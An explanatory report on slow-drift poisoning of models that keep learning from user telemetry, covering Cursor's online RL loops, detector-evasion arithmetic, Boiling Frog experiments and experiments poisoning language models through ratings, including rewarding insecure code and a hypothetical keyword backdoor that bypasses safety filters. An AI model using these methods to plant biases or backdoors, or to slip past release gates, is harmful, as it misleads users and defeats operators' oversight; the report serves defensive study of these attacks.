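# Slow-drift poisoning of models that keep learning from deployment telemetry

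## How deployed models learn from telemetry, and what slow poisoning is

Many machine-learning systems keep learning after their release from telemetry, the records of a deployed system's use and operation, such as clicks, ratings, accepted edits, error reports and logs. In each update cycle, the operator collects telemetry, trains the model on it, tests the result and deploys the new version to the same users, whose use of it produces the telemetry for the next cycle.

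Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data on purpose. When that data is telemetry, anyone who can use the system can write a little of it. In slow-drift poisoning, an attacker spreads the planted data over many update cycles. Each cycle shifts the model slightly, in a way that looks like ordinary variation, and the shifts add up to the change the attacker wants.

### One update cycle, from event to weights

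Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, has published a fairly full account of such a cycle. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product has been called Grok Build since the end of November 2026, but the accounts of its training use the older name. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer, its model for writing and editing code at a developer's request. In reinforcement learning (RL), the training program scores what the model does with a number, the reward, and makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Composer's main training uses simulated coding sessions, as the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor, 2026) explains. But a computer is much easier to simulate than the person who directs it, so the company added a stage that learns from real users.

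While the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) serves requests, code in the editor on the developer's own machine turns the developer's reactions into signals and sends them to Cursor's servers. A data pipeline there gathers billions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and converts the reactions into rewards. The training program then calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights to increase the rewards, which produces a candidate checkpoint. Cursor checks the candidate for significant regressions with a set of tests, called the release gate, that includes the company's own benchmark, CursorBench. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and its users generate the data for the next one. Each cycle takes about five hours, so running continuously would give about 1,750 cycles a year.

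One reason for the hurry is that the method works best on "on-policy" data, meaning data from the same version of the model that is now in training. Once the weights change, the reactions already collected are to an older version, and Cursor has to put the new one in front of users to learn more. Jackson and colleagues say that the objective is noisy even with fresh data, and that progress takes large batches. Large batches make an attack harder because they dilute what any one account contributes, but the noise makes small planted shifts harder to detect.

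Cursor's older and simpler model, Tab, shows what a reward looks like in numbers. Tab predicts the developer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the developer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, when Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gave a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the developer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

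0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. So the model learns to speak up when it has better than a one-in-four chance of acceptance and to stay silent otherwise. (The reward in production also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of possible jumps to other places in the code.) Tab's cycle was shorter than Composer's, at one and a half to two hours for deploying a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step.

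User feedback also reaches Cursor's models less directly. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes an outer loop in which the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, written comments and comparisons of checkpoints on live users to help decide what to test and what training problems to build next. A rating can therefore influence a model without serving as a reward. The talk does not establish that Cursor trains on every interaction.

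### Inputs, labels and rewards in other systems

Cursor's pace is unusual, but the arrangement is old and common. OutSystems, which makes tools for building applications with little hand-written code, ran a slower cycle. *Natural language to SQL in low-code platforms* (Aparicio, Arcadinho and colleagues, 2023) describes a model at the company that turns a plain-language request into a database query. The service stores the request and the layout of the database. Product telemetry shows whether the user kept, changed or deleted the proposed query, and includes the final version if the user changed it. Joining the two records gives a training example, with the request and layout as input and the user's final query as the correct answer.

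OutSystems checked those answers because people change their minds halfway through a task, so a final query may no longer match the original request. The company filtered the pairs with hand-built rules and a second model that estimates whether a query fits a request, then sent them through an internal labelling tool. Only about 1,000 pairs came from production, compared with 26,000 from paid crowd workers. A five-hour cycle over billions of tokens is too short for people to review each example this way.

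The same three roles recur elsewhere, though different telemetry fills them.

| System | Input | Label or reward |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion (Cursor Tab) | Code around the cursor | Reward: the user accepts or rejects the suggestion |
| Database queries (OutSystems) | The user's request and the database layout | Label: the query as the user left it |
| Spam filter | Message text, headers, sender's history | Label: "spam" and "not spam" reports |
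| Payment-fraud filter | Amount, merchant, device, account history | Label: a disputed charge, often weeks later |
| Recommender | The user's history and the items on display | Label or reward: clicks, viewing time, purchases |
| Malware detector | Files and behaviour records from customers' machines | Label: verdicts of analysts and other scanners, reports of false alarms |
| Intrusion detector | Network traffic and system logs | Often none: the system learns what normal traffic looks like |

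An intrusion detector that learns what is "normal" from unlabelled traffic trains on whatever arrives, so an attacker can influence it just by sending traffic.

### Where an outsider can write

The attacker in this threat model is an outsider with ordinary access. They can open accounts, often many sybil accounts (accounts that one party runs but that appear to belong to separate users). They can use the product, rate its answers, send whatever the client program can send, and test each new checkpoint to see how it has changed. They cannot edit the training code or the weights, or delete other people's data. The main limit on them is the attacker's share, the fraction of the training data in a cycle that they control.

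Ordinary use is the easiest way to poison the model, because the system is built to accept it. Suppose, under Tab's simplified reward, that honest developers accept a certain kind of suggestion 20% of the time, so the model should learn to withhold it. If one in sixteen reactions to that kind of suggestion came from accounts that always accept, the apparent rate would be 1/16 + (15/16 × 20%) = 25%, exactly at the threshold. The attacker needs that share only among reactions to one kind of suggestion, which may be a tiny part of the total. This calculation uses a toy reward and does not estimate what Cursor's real filters would let through.

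Ratings are a more direct channel, since users give them specifically to tell the operator what was good. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent program that learns from ratings which flight providers people like. An attacker's network of automated accounts gives five stars whenever the program picks a particular expensive scam provider, and one star when it picks a legitimate one. Over time, the program learns to pick the scam provider over legitimate ones.

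The client program also sends event reports. RLinf, an open-source project for reinforcement learning, built its own version of the Tab loop by modifying a coding plugin. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the plugin reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user makes some other edit or ten seconds pass without a Tab press. That report is the reward, and no separate model judges whether the suggestion was good. Because the plugin runs on the user's computer, whoever controls the computer can make it report something that never happened. Cursor's cycle also begins with code on the user's machine, and Jackson and colleagues do not describe how the company verifies what that code sends. They do warn that Composer itself may learn to cheat at any point between data collection and reward.

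Much of the content in server logs comes from outside, even though the operator's own machines write them. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, point out that cloud providers record text from clients unchanged, including file names, request parameters and the strings that client programs use to identify themselves. They worry that an attacker could hide instructions in a log that a language model later reads. Training on logs carries a similar risk, because a log can accurately record text that an attacker composed. They recommend separating the fields that the provider generates from those that the client supplies.

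The release gate is harder for an attacker to influence. CursorBench consists of tasks from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers, according to Cursor, so the public has no obvious way to add to it. Live comparisons are more exposed because they measure what users do. Cursor reported that with an improved Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits persisted in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Accounts that can contribute training data could in principle also contribute data to such an evaluation.

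### When the analytics change and the weights do not

Poisoned telemetry can do harm even if no model is trained on it. Zhang and colleagues describe a coding agent that chooses software libraries based on how often code that uses them has run successfully. An attacker sends the telemetry stream false reports that secure libraries failed and that a malicious one succeeded. The malicious library then has a higher success rate in the agent's internal statistics, and the agent recommends it to later users.

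In this constructed example, the false reports change a table of success rates that the agent consults. They don't change the model's weights, so this is not model poisoning, and the paper excludes attacks on the training stage. An operator who discovers the fraud can fix the problem by deleting the false reports and recomputing the table. If the operator had used the same reports as rewards in training, the model's weights would encode the preference for the malicious library, and deleting the reports would not remove it.

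### What makes poisoning slow

Slow-drift poisoning is an attack on a model that is repeatedly updated on data the attacker can write to. The attacker moves the model in small steps, each within the range of ordinary variation. The steps achieve the attacker's aim only when they accumulate.

The last two properties make the attack hard to catch. Suppose a release gate compares each checkpoint with the previous one and allows a drop of 0.1 percentage points on some test, because random variation is about that large. An attacker who causes exactly that drop every cycle will lower the score by ten points after 100 cycles without failing any comparison. At five hours a cycle, this takes about three weeks.

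The attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay was sudden and very public, unlike slow poisoning, and the remedy was obvious. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and designed it to pick up the casual speech of young people. It was soon posting racist abuse. According to the BBC's *Tay*, the company switched it off within 24 hours and blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. People often cite Tay as the classic case of a model that its users poisoned, but the evidence for that is limited. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) noted that users reportedly produced some of the worst tweets by asking the bot to repeat what they had written, which requires no learning. Tay generated other replies itself, but Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw, so outsiders can't tell how much of the damage came from training.

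In one-off data poisoning, the attacker plants examples before training, for instance on web pages that a developer will later collect. The attacker usually gets one attempt, with little idea of what the rest of the data will look like, and the defender can inspect a fixed data set for as long as they like. An attacker who poisons telemetry can try again in every cycle and adjust to what the last attempt achieved. However, unlike the one-off attacker, they have to contend with honest users who keep adding data, which may counteract the poisoning.

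### What the attacker may want

Some attackers only want to make the model worse. In the standard early demonstration, published in 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless. The attacker's messages were full of ordinary words and were correctly labeled as spam, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam and misclassified legitimate mail that contained them. General degradation is a poor goal for a slow-drift attack because it shows up in the metrics that every operator watches.

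A targeted bias changes how a model treats one thing, such as a product, a person or a software library, and leaves most of its behaviour alone. It hardly affects average quality because few cases are involved. Nelson and colleagues also described an attack of this kind, which kept a victim from receiving particular emails. The scam flight provider is another example.

A backdoor makes a model show the planted behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical attacker who compromises a data source for automated fine-tuning and adds examples that reward an agent for bypassing its safety filters whenever certain keywords appear. The operator then deploys the new weights without anyone reviewing what changed. Tests without the keywords would not reveal the backdoor. An outsider with ordinary access couldn't compromise the data source this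 way. It is harder to say whether they could create a backdoor through ratings and clicks alone, and experiments are needed to find out.

Blinding a detector means teaching a spam, fraud, malware or intrusion detector to accept what it should flag. Security companies use the term "model skewing" for contaminating the training sample to shift the boundary between what a classifier accepts and what it blocks. Kaspersky, writing on Securelist about its own anti-spam model, rated poisoning as far more dangerous to that model than inputs crafted to fool it once trained. It reasoned that attackers cannot probe the model directly, because it is one component of a larger system, but their mail can still reach its training data. Blinding suits a slow attacker well because the detector keeps catching everyone else's attacks and its overall statistics stay normal.

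### Why the model cannot refuse to change

Models are retrained because the data changes on its own, so a defender can't reasonably treat every shift as suspect. Concept drift is change over time in the data's distribution, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, whatever the cause. Legitimate drift is the part caused by real changes in users, tasks or the world.

Concept drift takes several forms. In sudden drift, a new pattern replaces the old one all at once, as when a popular programming library releases an incompatible version and code completions that worked the day before fail. In gradual drift, the data contains both patterns, with more of the new one each month, because some developers switch to the new version immediately and others stay on the old one for a year. In incremental drift, the pattern itself changes in small steps. For example, the wording of a common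 email fraud might change a little each week until the latest messages share almost nothing with the first.

Slow-drift poisoning can look like gradual drift if the attacker increases the number of planted examples each cycle, or like incremental drift if the attacker edits the examples step by step. Zhang and colleagues list model drift and live data poisoning as separate threats, yet both can enter through user feedback. The central difficulty for a defender is whether any test can distinguish them.

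Freezing the model avoids the problem but also prevents useful learning. A frozen spam filter can't adapt as senders rewrite their messages to get through, so freezing it helps the attackers. A frozen coding model keeps recommending last year's libraries. Even when conditions don't change, the operator gives up improvements. The version of Tab that Cursor trained on user reactions made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

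### Attempts on record

The best-known public evidence that people try this on a working system comes from Google. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw Gmail's filter off by using the "not spam" button, which every Gmail user has, to report massive amounts of spam. Google counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

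Bursztein also described campaigns that turn feedback against legitimate content. In 2017, for example, a group of users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's ranking in app stores. The case shows how easily a group can organise false ratings in bulk, though it concerned a ranking and nothing in it suggests that a model's weights changed.

The public record is thin. The Gmail description is eight years old and consists of a paragraph and a chart. It omits how many accounts took part and how far any of the attempts moved the filter. It also covers only large attempts, which Google noticed because of their size. A campaign that kept within ordinary variation would leave no spike on a chart, and an operator who did find one would have little reason to publish it. The shortage of known cases is therefore weak evidence that slow campaigns are rare,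 though it gives no reason to think they are common.

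## Estimating how far an attacker can move the model

How far a slow poisoning campaign can move a model depends on how much each planted example shifts it, how quickly the model forgets those examples, and how strongly honest data pulls it back. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large neural network, but for one very simple learner it takes only a few lines of algebra. The result shows which quantities to look for in more complicated systems.

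### A detector that follows a running average

The learner is an anomaly detector of a type long used to protect computer networks. It represents each event, such as a web request, as a point in space and keeps a running average of these points, called the centre. If a new point lies within a fixed distance *r* of the centre, the detector accepts it as normal and adds it to the average. Otherwise it raises an alarm and leaves the average unchanged. The centre can therefore follow gradual changes in traffic.

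Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out what an attacker can do to such a detector. The attacker wants it to accept a particular target outside the radius *r*, such as a break-in request. The detector discards points beyond the radius, so the attacker's best choice is a point exactly *r* from the current centre, in the direction of the target. The detector accepts it, the centre moves slightly towards it, and the attacker can place the next point slightly closer to the target.

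Suppose first that the detector has a fixed memory of *n* points, and that each new point takes 1/*n* of the weight in the average while the old average keeps the rest. A point at distance *r* then moves the centre by *r*/*n*. After *m* attack points the centre has moved by

*mr*/*n*,

which grows in a straight line without limit.

Now suppose that the detector never forgets. Its average covers *n* clean points at the start and one more after each attack point, so the steps shrink: *r*/(*n* + 1), then *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *m* attack points they add up to about

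*r* ln(1 + *m*/*n*).

With *n* = 1,000 and a target 3*r* from the original centre, moving the centre all the way to the target takes 3,000 attack points with a fixed memory and about 19,100 with a growing one. The detector accepts the target as soon as the centre comes within *r* of it, so the attacker needs a shift of only 2*r*, which takes 2,000 points with a fixed memory and about 6,400 with a growing one. Each further radius requires another 1,000 points with the fixed memory, but roughly triples the number of points needed with the growing one.

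How far an attacker can move the centre also depends on how the detector discards old data. Many systems train on a sliding window, which drops the oldest point whenever a new one arrives. At the start of an attack, each planted point therefore replaces a clean one. The first *n* attack points move the centre by about 1.72*r*, compared with *r* for the fading average, and the speed later settles at around 2*r* for every *n* points. The attack also progressed linearly when Kloft and Laskov dropped whichever stored point was closest to the new one, a rule that might be expected to preserve some variety. In data with many dimensions, it went faster than against the fading average.

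Letting a detector's memory grow forever largely defeats the purpose of updating it, although it looks much safer. Once the detector has averaged ten million points, it barely responds to the next ten thousand, whether they come from an attacker or from a real change in user behavior.

### How honest traffic holds the centre back

These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. In a deployed system, honest users keep sending data too. Let *v* be the attacker's share, and suppose that honest points still average out at the original centre and that the detector accepts all of them. When the centre has moved a distance *D*, an attack point pushes it forward by *r*/*n*, and an honest point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The expected change per point is

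[*vr* − (1 − *v*)*D*]/*n*.

This falls to zero when *D* = *vr*/(1 − *v*), and the centre stops there. An attacker with 5% of the data can hold the centre 0.053*r* from where it started, and one with 20% can hold it 0.25*r* away.

The ceiling doesn't depend on the memory length *n*, which affects only how fast the centre approaches it. With the fading average, the centre covers about 95% of the distance in 3*n*/(1 − *v*) points, or some 3,200 points for a 5% share and a memory of 1,000. A growing memory has the same ceiling but takes longer to reach it. An attacker with a fixed share therefore gains almost nothing by continuing for a year instead of a month if honest data keeps pulling the centre back.

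The formula also implies that an attacker needs a share *D*/(1 + *D*) of all traffic to move the centre by *D* radii. The target 3*r* away requires a shift of 2*r*, so the attacker would need two-thirds of all traffic.

Real targets can be much closer. Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a German research institute, trained the detector on a sample of them, and measured how far 20 real exploits lay outside its boundary. The distances ranged from 0.058*r* to 0.179*r*, so by the formula an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Simulated attacks closely matched these predictions. For the most distant exploit, the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. For the nearest, it succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%. Producing 5% of the traffic would be hard on a very busy site, but on a quiet one it might take a few hundred requests a day.

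The ceiling depends on the detector accepting every honest point, which an attack can prevent. As the centre moves towards the target, honest points on the far side start to fall outside the radius. The detector then discards these points, which had been pulling the centre back hardest.

A small example shows how abruptly this can happen. Half of the honest points lie 0.9*r* to the left of the original centre and half 0.9*r* to the right, the attacker pushes right, and the memory is long enough to make random fluctuations negligible. An attacker with a 5% share holds the centre at 0.053*r*, where the detector still accepts every point. With a 10% share, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.11*r*. But once the centre passes 0.1*r*, every honest point on the left is more than *r* away and the detector rejects it. The remaining honest points now pull to the right as well, and the centre doesn't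 stop until it reaches 1.12*r*, about 21 times the displacement with a 5% share.

By then the detector is also rejecting half of all honest traffic, which any operator would notice. Kloft and Laskov use this as a safeguard. If the detector rejects more than a fraction α of honest points, the operator stops the updates and restores a safe state. Under this rule, and assuming that honest data is symmetrical around the centre, the expected displacement cannot exceed

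*r*[*v* + α(1 − *v*)]/[(1 − *v*)(1 − α)].

For a 5% share, a 0.5% cap on false alarms gives 0.058*r*, barely above the original ceiling, and a 10% cap gives 0.17*r*. In the tests, the 0.5% cap was loose enough not to interrupt normal operation, but the honest requests came from a fixed pool that did not drift. When users' behavior changes, false alarms rise even without an attack, and the operator has to choose between a looser cap and a detector that keeps switching off its own updates.

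### The boiling frog experiments

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) had already tested slow poisoning on a more realistic detector, which monitors traffic on every link of an internet backbone. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few directions in which data varies most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together over the day and week, so four directions capture most of the normal variation. The detector measures the variation outside those four directions and raises an alarm when it is too large.

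The attacker wants to knock a victim offline by sending a flood of traffic across the network without setting off the alarm. Beforehand, they send junk traffic, called chaff, along the route the flood will take, adding more when the route is already busy. This makes traffic there vary more. When the operator next retrains the detector, PCA treats this variation as one of the normal patterns, so the later flood leaves a smaller unexplained remainder.

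Rubinstein and colleagues used traffic measurements taken every five minutes from Abilene, the 12-node backbone of the Internet2 research network. The clean detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. After one week of chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the poisoned detector missed 28%. Raising the miss rate to 50% in one week required a traffic increase of about 18%.

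In the slow version, called "Boiling Frog" after the folk tale, the operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything the current detector flagged. The attacker adds enough chaff to make traffic on the target links grow by a fixed percentage each week. The experiments covered weekly growth of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. At 5%, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. At 15%, it missed more than 70%. Three steps of 5% compound to about 16%, close to the 18% needed in a single week, but no week differs much from the one before.

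Removing flagged data helped little. On the three slower schedules, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week. On the 15% schedule, it rejected much more at first, but the rate fell to the same level within about a month because the detector had trained on so much of the chaff it failed to reject. An earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), reported that using more principal components did not help either.

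The ceiling from the previous calculation did not protect the detector here because the attacker's share kept growing. By the third week of 5% growth, chaff made up about 14% of the traffic on the target links. The detector also discarded data older than a week, so the months of clean traffic before the attack no longer affected it.

These numbers have two caveats. The attacker needs control of a router or of machines at the right entry point, which is more than an ordinary user has. The multi-week traffic was also synthetic, with no drift from one week to the next. Six months of real Abilene data drifted so much that the PCA detector didn't work reliably from week to week even without an attack. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that stable traffic is the easy case for the detector, so its failure there is strong evidence against it. That seems right about the detector, but it leaves open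 whether real drift would have hidden the chaff or made it ineffective.

### When the attacker needs the model to be wrong

The flood attacker needs a bad detector on only one day, whereas the owner of the scam flight provider described earlier would profit from every version of the travel agent that recommends it. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) formalised this difference in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*. In their "semi-online" setting, the attacker cares only about the final model. In the "fully-online" setting, the attacker tries to maximise the total damage over all the models produced along the way.

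They tested both kinds of attack on simple linear classifiers, which learned from streams of 400 examples to separate spam from legitimate mail, or one kind of image from another. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance, including its order, and could rewrite a limited number of examples. Attacking the final model was generally easier than attacking every intermediate model. If the classifier's learning rate (the size of the adjustment it makes for each example) stayed constant or shrank slowly, the best attacks on the final model altered examples near the end of the stream. Attacks on every intermediate model tended to start early, because early damage affects more of those models.

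Classifiers whose learning rate shrank quickly were the most vulnerable, and in both settings the best attack on them struck at the start. Shrinking steps made the averaging detector much harder to attack because it had already averaged 1,000 clean points when the attack began, whereas these classifiers were exposed from the first and largest step. A learner that adapts less and less over time preserves what it learned early, so the early data has to be clean.

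An attacker can't realistically know the whole stream in advance, but may not need to. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treats poisoning as an optimal control problem. At each step, the attacker sees the current model and the next training example, and may alter the example. The attacker tries to keep the sum of two penalties low over time. One grows with the size of each alteration, and the other applies at every step when the model isn't doing what the attacker wants.

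The attacker chooses each alteration by estimating from past data what future data will look like, planning several steps ahead, and carrying out only the first step before planning again. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard proved that the attacker's loss from not knowing the true distribution is at most proportional to the error in its estimate. When the data comes from a finite set, their bound on this loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples observed, so observing four times as many examples halves it. The proof assumes that the clean data does not drift and that the attacker knows how the model updates itself.

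Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, used the same approach to find where a model ends up under permanent attack. Their attacker alters only the labels, blending the correct answer with the one that the attacker wants. Let *C* be the cost that the attacker places on altering labels, so that a low *C* means a strong attack. For a linear model that trains on very large batches, the best attack moves the model a fraction

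1/(1 + *C*)

of the way from the correct model to the attacker's target, where it stays. At *C* = 3 that is a quarter of the way, and at *C* = 1 it is half.

The model's displacement grows smoothly as the attack gets stronger, but its accuracy drops suddenly. If an attacker wants a classifier with two possible answers to give the wrong one every time, the classifier's scores shrink but keep the right sign until it has moved halfway to the attacker's target, so every answer is still correct. Past halfway, the signs flip and every answer is wrong. A release gate that measured only accuracy would therefore not detect the first half of the movement. With smaller batches, random variation makes the drop more gradual. Margiotta and colleagues found a similarly steep drop when they attacked a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and the same general pattern in larger image networks.

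Batch size also affects how far a "greedy" attacker, who looks only one step ahead, can move the model. At *C* = 1, the theory gives an average displacement of 75% of the way to the target if the model updates after every example, 55% for batches of ten, and 50% for very large batches. The attacker adjusts to each batch as it arrives and can exploit the greater variation between small batches. This supports the earlier point that large batches, such as those Cursor uses, make an attack harder.

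The two analyses differ on how much planning helps the attacker. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard found that a greedy method did poorly compared with planning ahead. Margiotta and colleagues found that a greedy attack could do about as well as one with full knowledge of the future, if the attacker first used past data to tune the weight given to the next step. These results may not conflict, since the methods and tasks were different, but a defender should probably not assume that the attacker needs sophisticated planning. In both analyses, the attacker could see the current model and alter the data on its way to the learner, and no defence was in place. An attacker who can only add ratings or clicks has much less control.

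### Quiet preparation followed by a sudden collapse

In all of these attacks, the model gets steadily closer to what the attacker wants. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents one in which the model's accuracy hardly changes for a long time and then collapses in a single update.

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and a mid-sized image classifier that had already trained for 20,000 steps on clean data. A single greedily poisoned batch, built to do as much damage as possible at once, cut accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. The accumulative attack instead manipulated 1,000 successive updates, each meant to keep accuracy steady while moving the weights to a place where the update from one particular later batch would do great harm. After those 1,000 steps, accuracy was still 82.09%. The model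 then trained on the later batch, which was entirely clean, and accuracy fell to 27.66%.

An operator watching accuracy would have seen it dip by just over one percentage point before the collapse. The batch that triggered the collapse had nothing wrong with it, so inspecting it would not have helped. Rolling the model back one step would restore accuracy but keep the weights that had made the collapse possible.

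The attack requires a great deal of access, though. The attacker must know the model's weights at every step, know in advance which batch will set off the collapse, and control every batch in the quiet phase. The main result also comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute updates to a shared model and send a central server those updates instead of their data. The attacker altered the updates directly, which users can't do when a central server trains the model on their clicks and ratings.

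When Pang and colleagues allowed the attacker to alter only the training images, the final step lowered accuracy by at most about 12 percentage points, even with a poisoned final batch. When the attacker could alter only 10% of each batch, the drop was between two and six points. In the federated version, making the limit on the size of each update 100 times tighter left accuracy at about 81% after the final batch. For the case of an outsider who writes to telemetry, the experiment is mainly useful as a warning that a model can become fragile without its measured accuracy falling.

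### The quantities to estimate

The same five quantities determine the displacement of a recommender or a coding model, and an operator can estimate each of them, although there is no formula for the displacement itself.

As the earlier Tab example showed, the attacker's share matters mainly on the topic under attack. Suppose a coding assistant receives a million reactions in a cycle, and an attacker sends 100 of them, all about one obscure software library. The attacker's overall share is 0.01%, for which the averaging formula gives a ceiling of 0.0001*r*. If honest users sent only 200 reactions about that library, the attacker's share of reactions on that topic is one-third, and the ceiling is 0.5*r*. Neural networks don't keep topics separate, so the true effect will lie somewhere between those extremes. The useful estimate is the share that a few hundred sybil accounts could reach on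 the rarest topic that matters.

Step size, the counterpart of *r*/*n*, is how much one accepted example can change the model's behaviour. It depends on the learning rate, the batch size and any limits on what a single example or account can contribute. For large models, the practical way to find it is to plant known examples in a copy of the pipeline, run an update cycle and measure what changes. The measurements need to cover more than accuracy, because accuracy can lag far behind changes in the weights.

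Memory length is how long data keeps influencing new checkpoints after it arrives. If an operator retrains from scratch on the past week's data, the memory length is one week. An operator who keeps updating the same weights has no clear cut-off, and needs to test how quickly the model loses something it learned once the relevant data stops arriving.

The displacement grows with the number of cycles until it reaches its ceiling. In the averaging model, if each cycle replaces 10% of the memory and the attacker's share is 5%, the centre covers 95% of the distance to the ceiling in about 30 cycles. At Cursor's pace of five hours a cycle, that takes just over six days. If there is no honest data on the topic, the displacement has no ceiling, and the same 30 cycles would move the centre by 3*r*.

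The pull of honest data is therefore the most important of the five and the hardest to estimate. It is strong where many independent users keep correcting the same mistake, and weak where few users encounter it or can recognise it. Filters can weaken it by discarding honest examples that no longer fit the shifted model. The model's own output can also weaken it. For example, if a coding assistant starts suggesting a library and busy developers accept it, their honest reactions push the model in the attacker's direction.

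## Judging the evidence on models trained from user feedback

The attacks described so far worked on running averages, linear classifiers and image models. For large language models, the evidence has to come from experiments. Research since 2025 shows that a small number of planted examples can change a model's answers, but nearly all of it tests a single round of training. A slow campaign depends on what the model retains from one update cycle to the next.

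### From a rating to a change in the weights

Preference training adjusts a language model towards answers that people rated well. One method, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), uses single ratings, such as a thumbs-up on one answer. The training program keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training. For each rated answer, it calculates how much more likely the current model is to give that answer than the frozen copy was. Call the logarithm of that ratio *r*. Training then reduces the quantity

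1 − σ(*fβ*[*r* − *z*]),

where *f* is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, *z* measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the frozen copy, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant *β* controls how far an answer's probability can move before further ratings stop having much effect. A thumbs-up therefore changes the weights so that *r* rises and the answer becomes more likely, and a thumbs-down does the opposite. The push is strongest when *r* equals *z*, as it does at the start of training.

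DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where someone preferred one to the other. It reduces

−log σ(*β*[*r*₁ − *r*₂]),

where *r*₁ belongs to the preferred answer and *r*₂ to the rejected one, so training widens the gap between them. Both methods change weights that the model uses for every prompt. A rating in one conversation can therefore affect answers in others.

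Users of a chat service can only reinforce answers that the model has already produced, but this restriction protects the model less than it seems to, because users write the prompts. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, point out that an attacker can choose a prompt that leaves the model about equally likely to give an honest answer or a false one, then reward the false one whenever it appears. The attacker needs this balance because a false answer that never appears can't be rewarded, and training can hardly increase the likelihood of one that always appears. The prompt also has to resemble the question that the attacker wants to influence, so that the change carries over.

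Models do produce such mixtures on request. In tests, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47%, and Zephyr-7B 68%. Hillel and colleagues went on to train the last two, which are small open models with about 7 billion parameters.

### What one user's ratings achieved

The standard experiment used 2,000 training examples, of which 200 simulated the attacker's rated conversations. The other 1,800 came from a public collection of rated answers and represented honest users. With Hillel and colleagues' batch size, one pass through the data takes only about 61 weight updates. The main results are for Zephyr trained with KTO, with Qwen as a cross-check.

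One attack aimed to make a model treat an invented animal, the "wag", as real. The model chose the false claim in 5% of two-option questions before training and in 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question itself. Guessing would score 50%, so the 51% shows only that the attack removed the model's preference for the true answer, which is a weaker result than making it favour the false one. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a release gate built on such a test would not have detected the attack.

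False financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market, worked better. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and 80.7% after it. The rate was still 73% when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 clean ones, which cut the attacker's share from 10% to about 1%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while honest ratings on other subjects push in unrelated directions and don't cancel them.

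In the most worrying result, the attacker rewarded code that skips a standard security check when connecting to a financial service. The trained model chose the insecure version in 53% of two-option questions and wrote it in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding requests, which are much closer to real use.

The invented animal and the false news rarely carried over to simple or open-ended questions. Hillel and colleagues tried data sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% of them poisoned. Even with 2,000 poisoned examples, the most in that range, the model gave its usual answers when simply asked what a wag was. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false claim appeared in 16% of open-ended answers, a poor result for an attacker who supplies that much of the feedback.

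In a comparison run, the researchers put the plain question and the false answer directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do, and 200 examples were enough to make 93% of open-ended answers false. Preference training can therefore teach a new "fact" easily. The attack fell short mostly because what the model learned from the attacker's contrived prompts didn't transfer to an ordinary question. Hillel and colleagues expect that more ratings would close this gap, but the 16% is weak evidence for that.

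The results also suggest that it is harder to teach a model a new concept that conflicts with what it knows than to make it more likely to do something it already does. Insecure code is more common than wags in language models' training data. If this is right, a defender should worry less about invented facts and more about choices between familiar options, such as which software library or flight provider to recommend.

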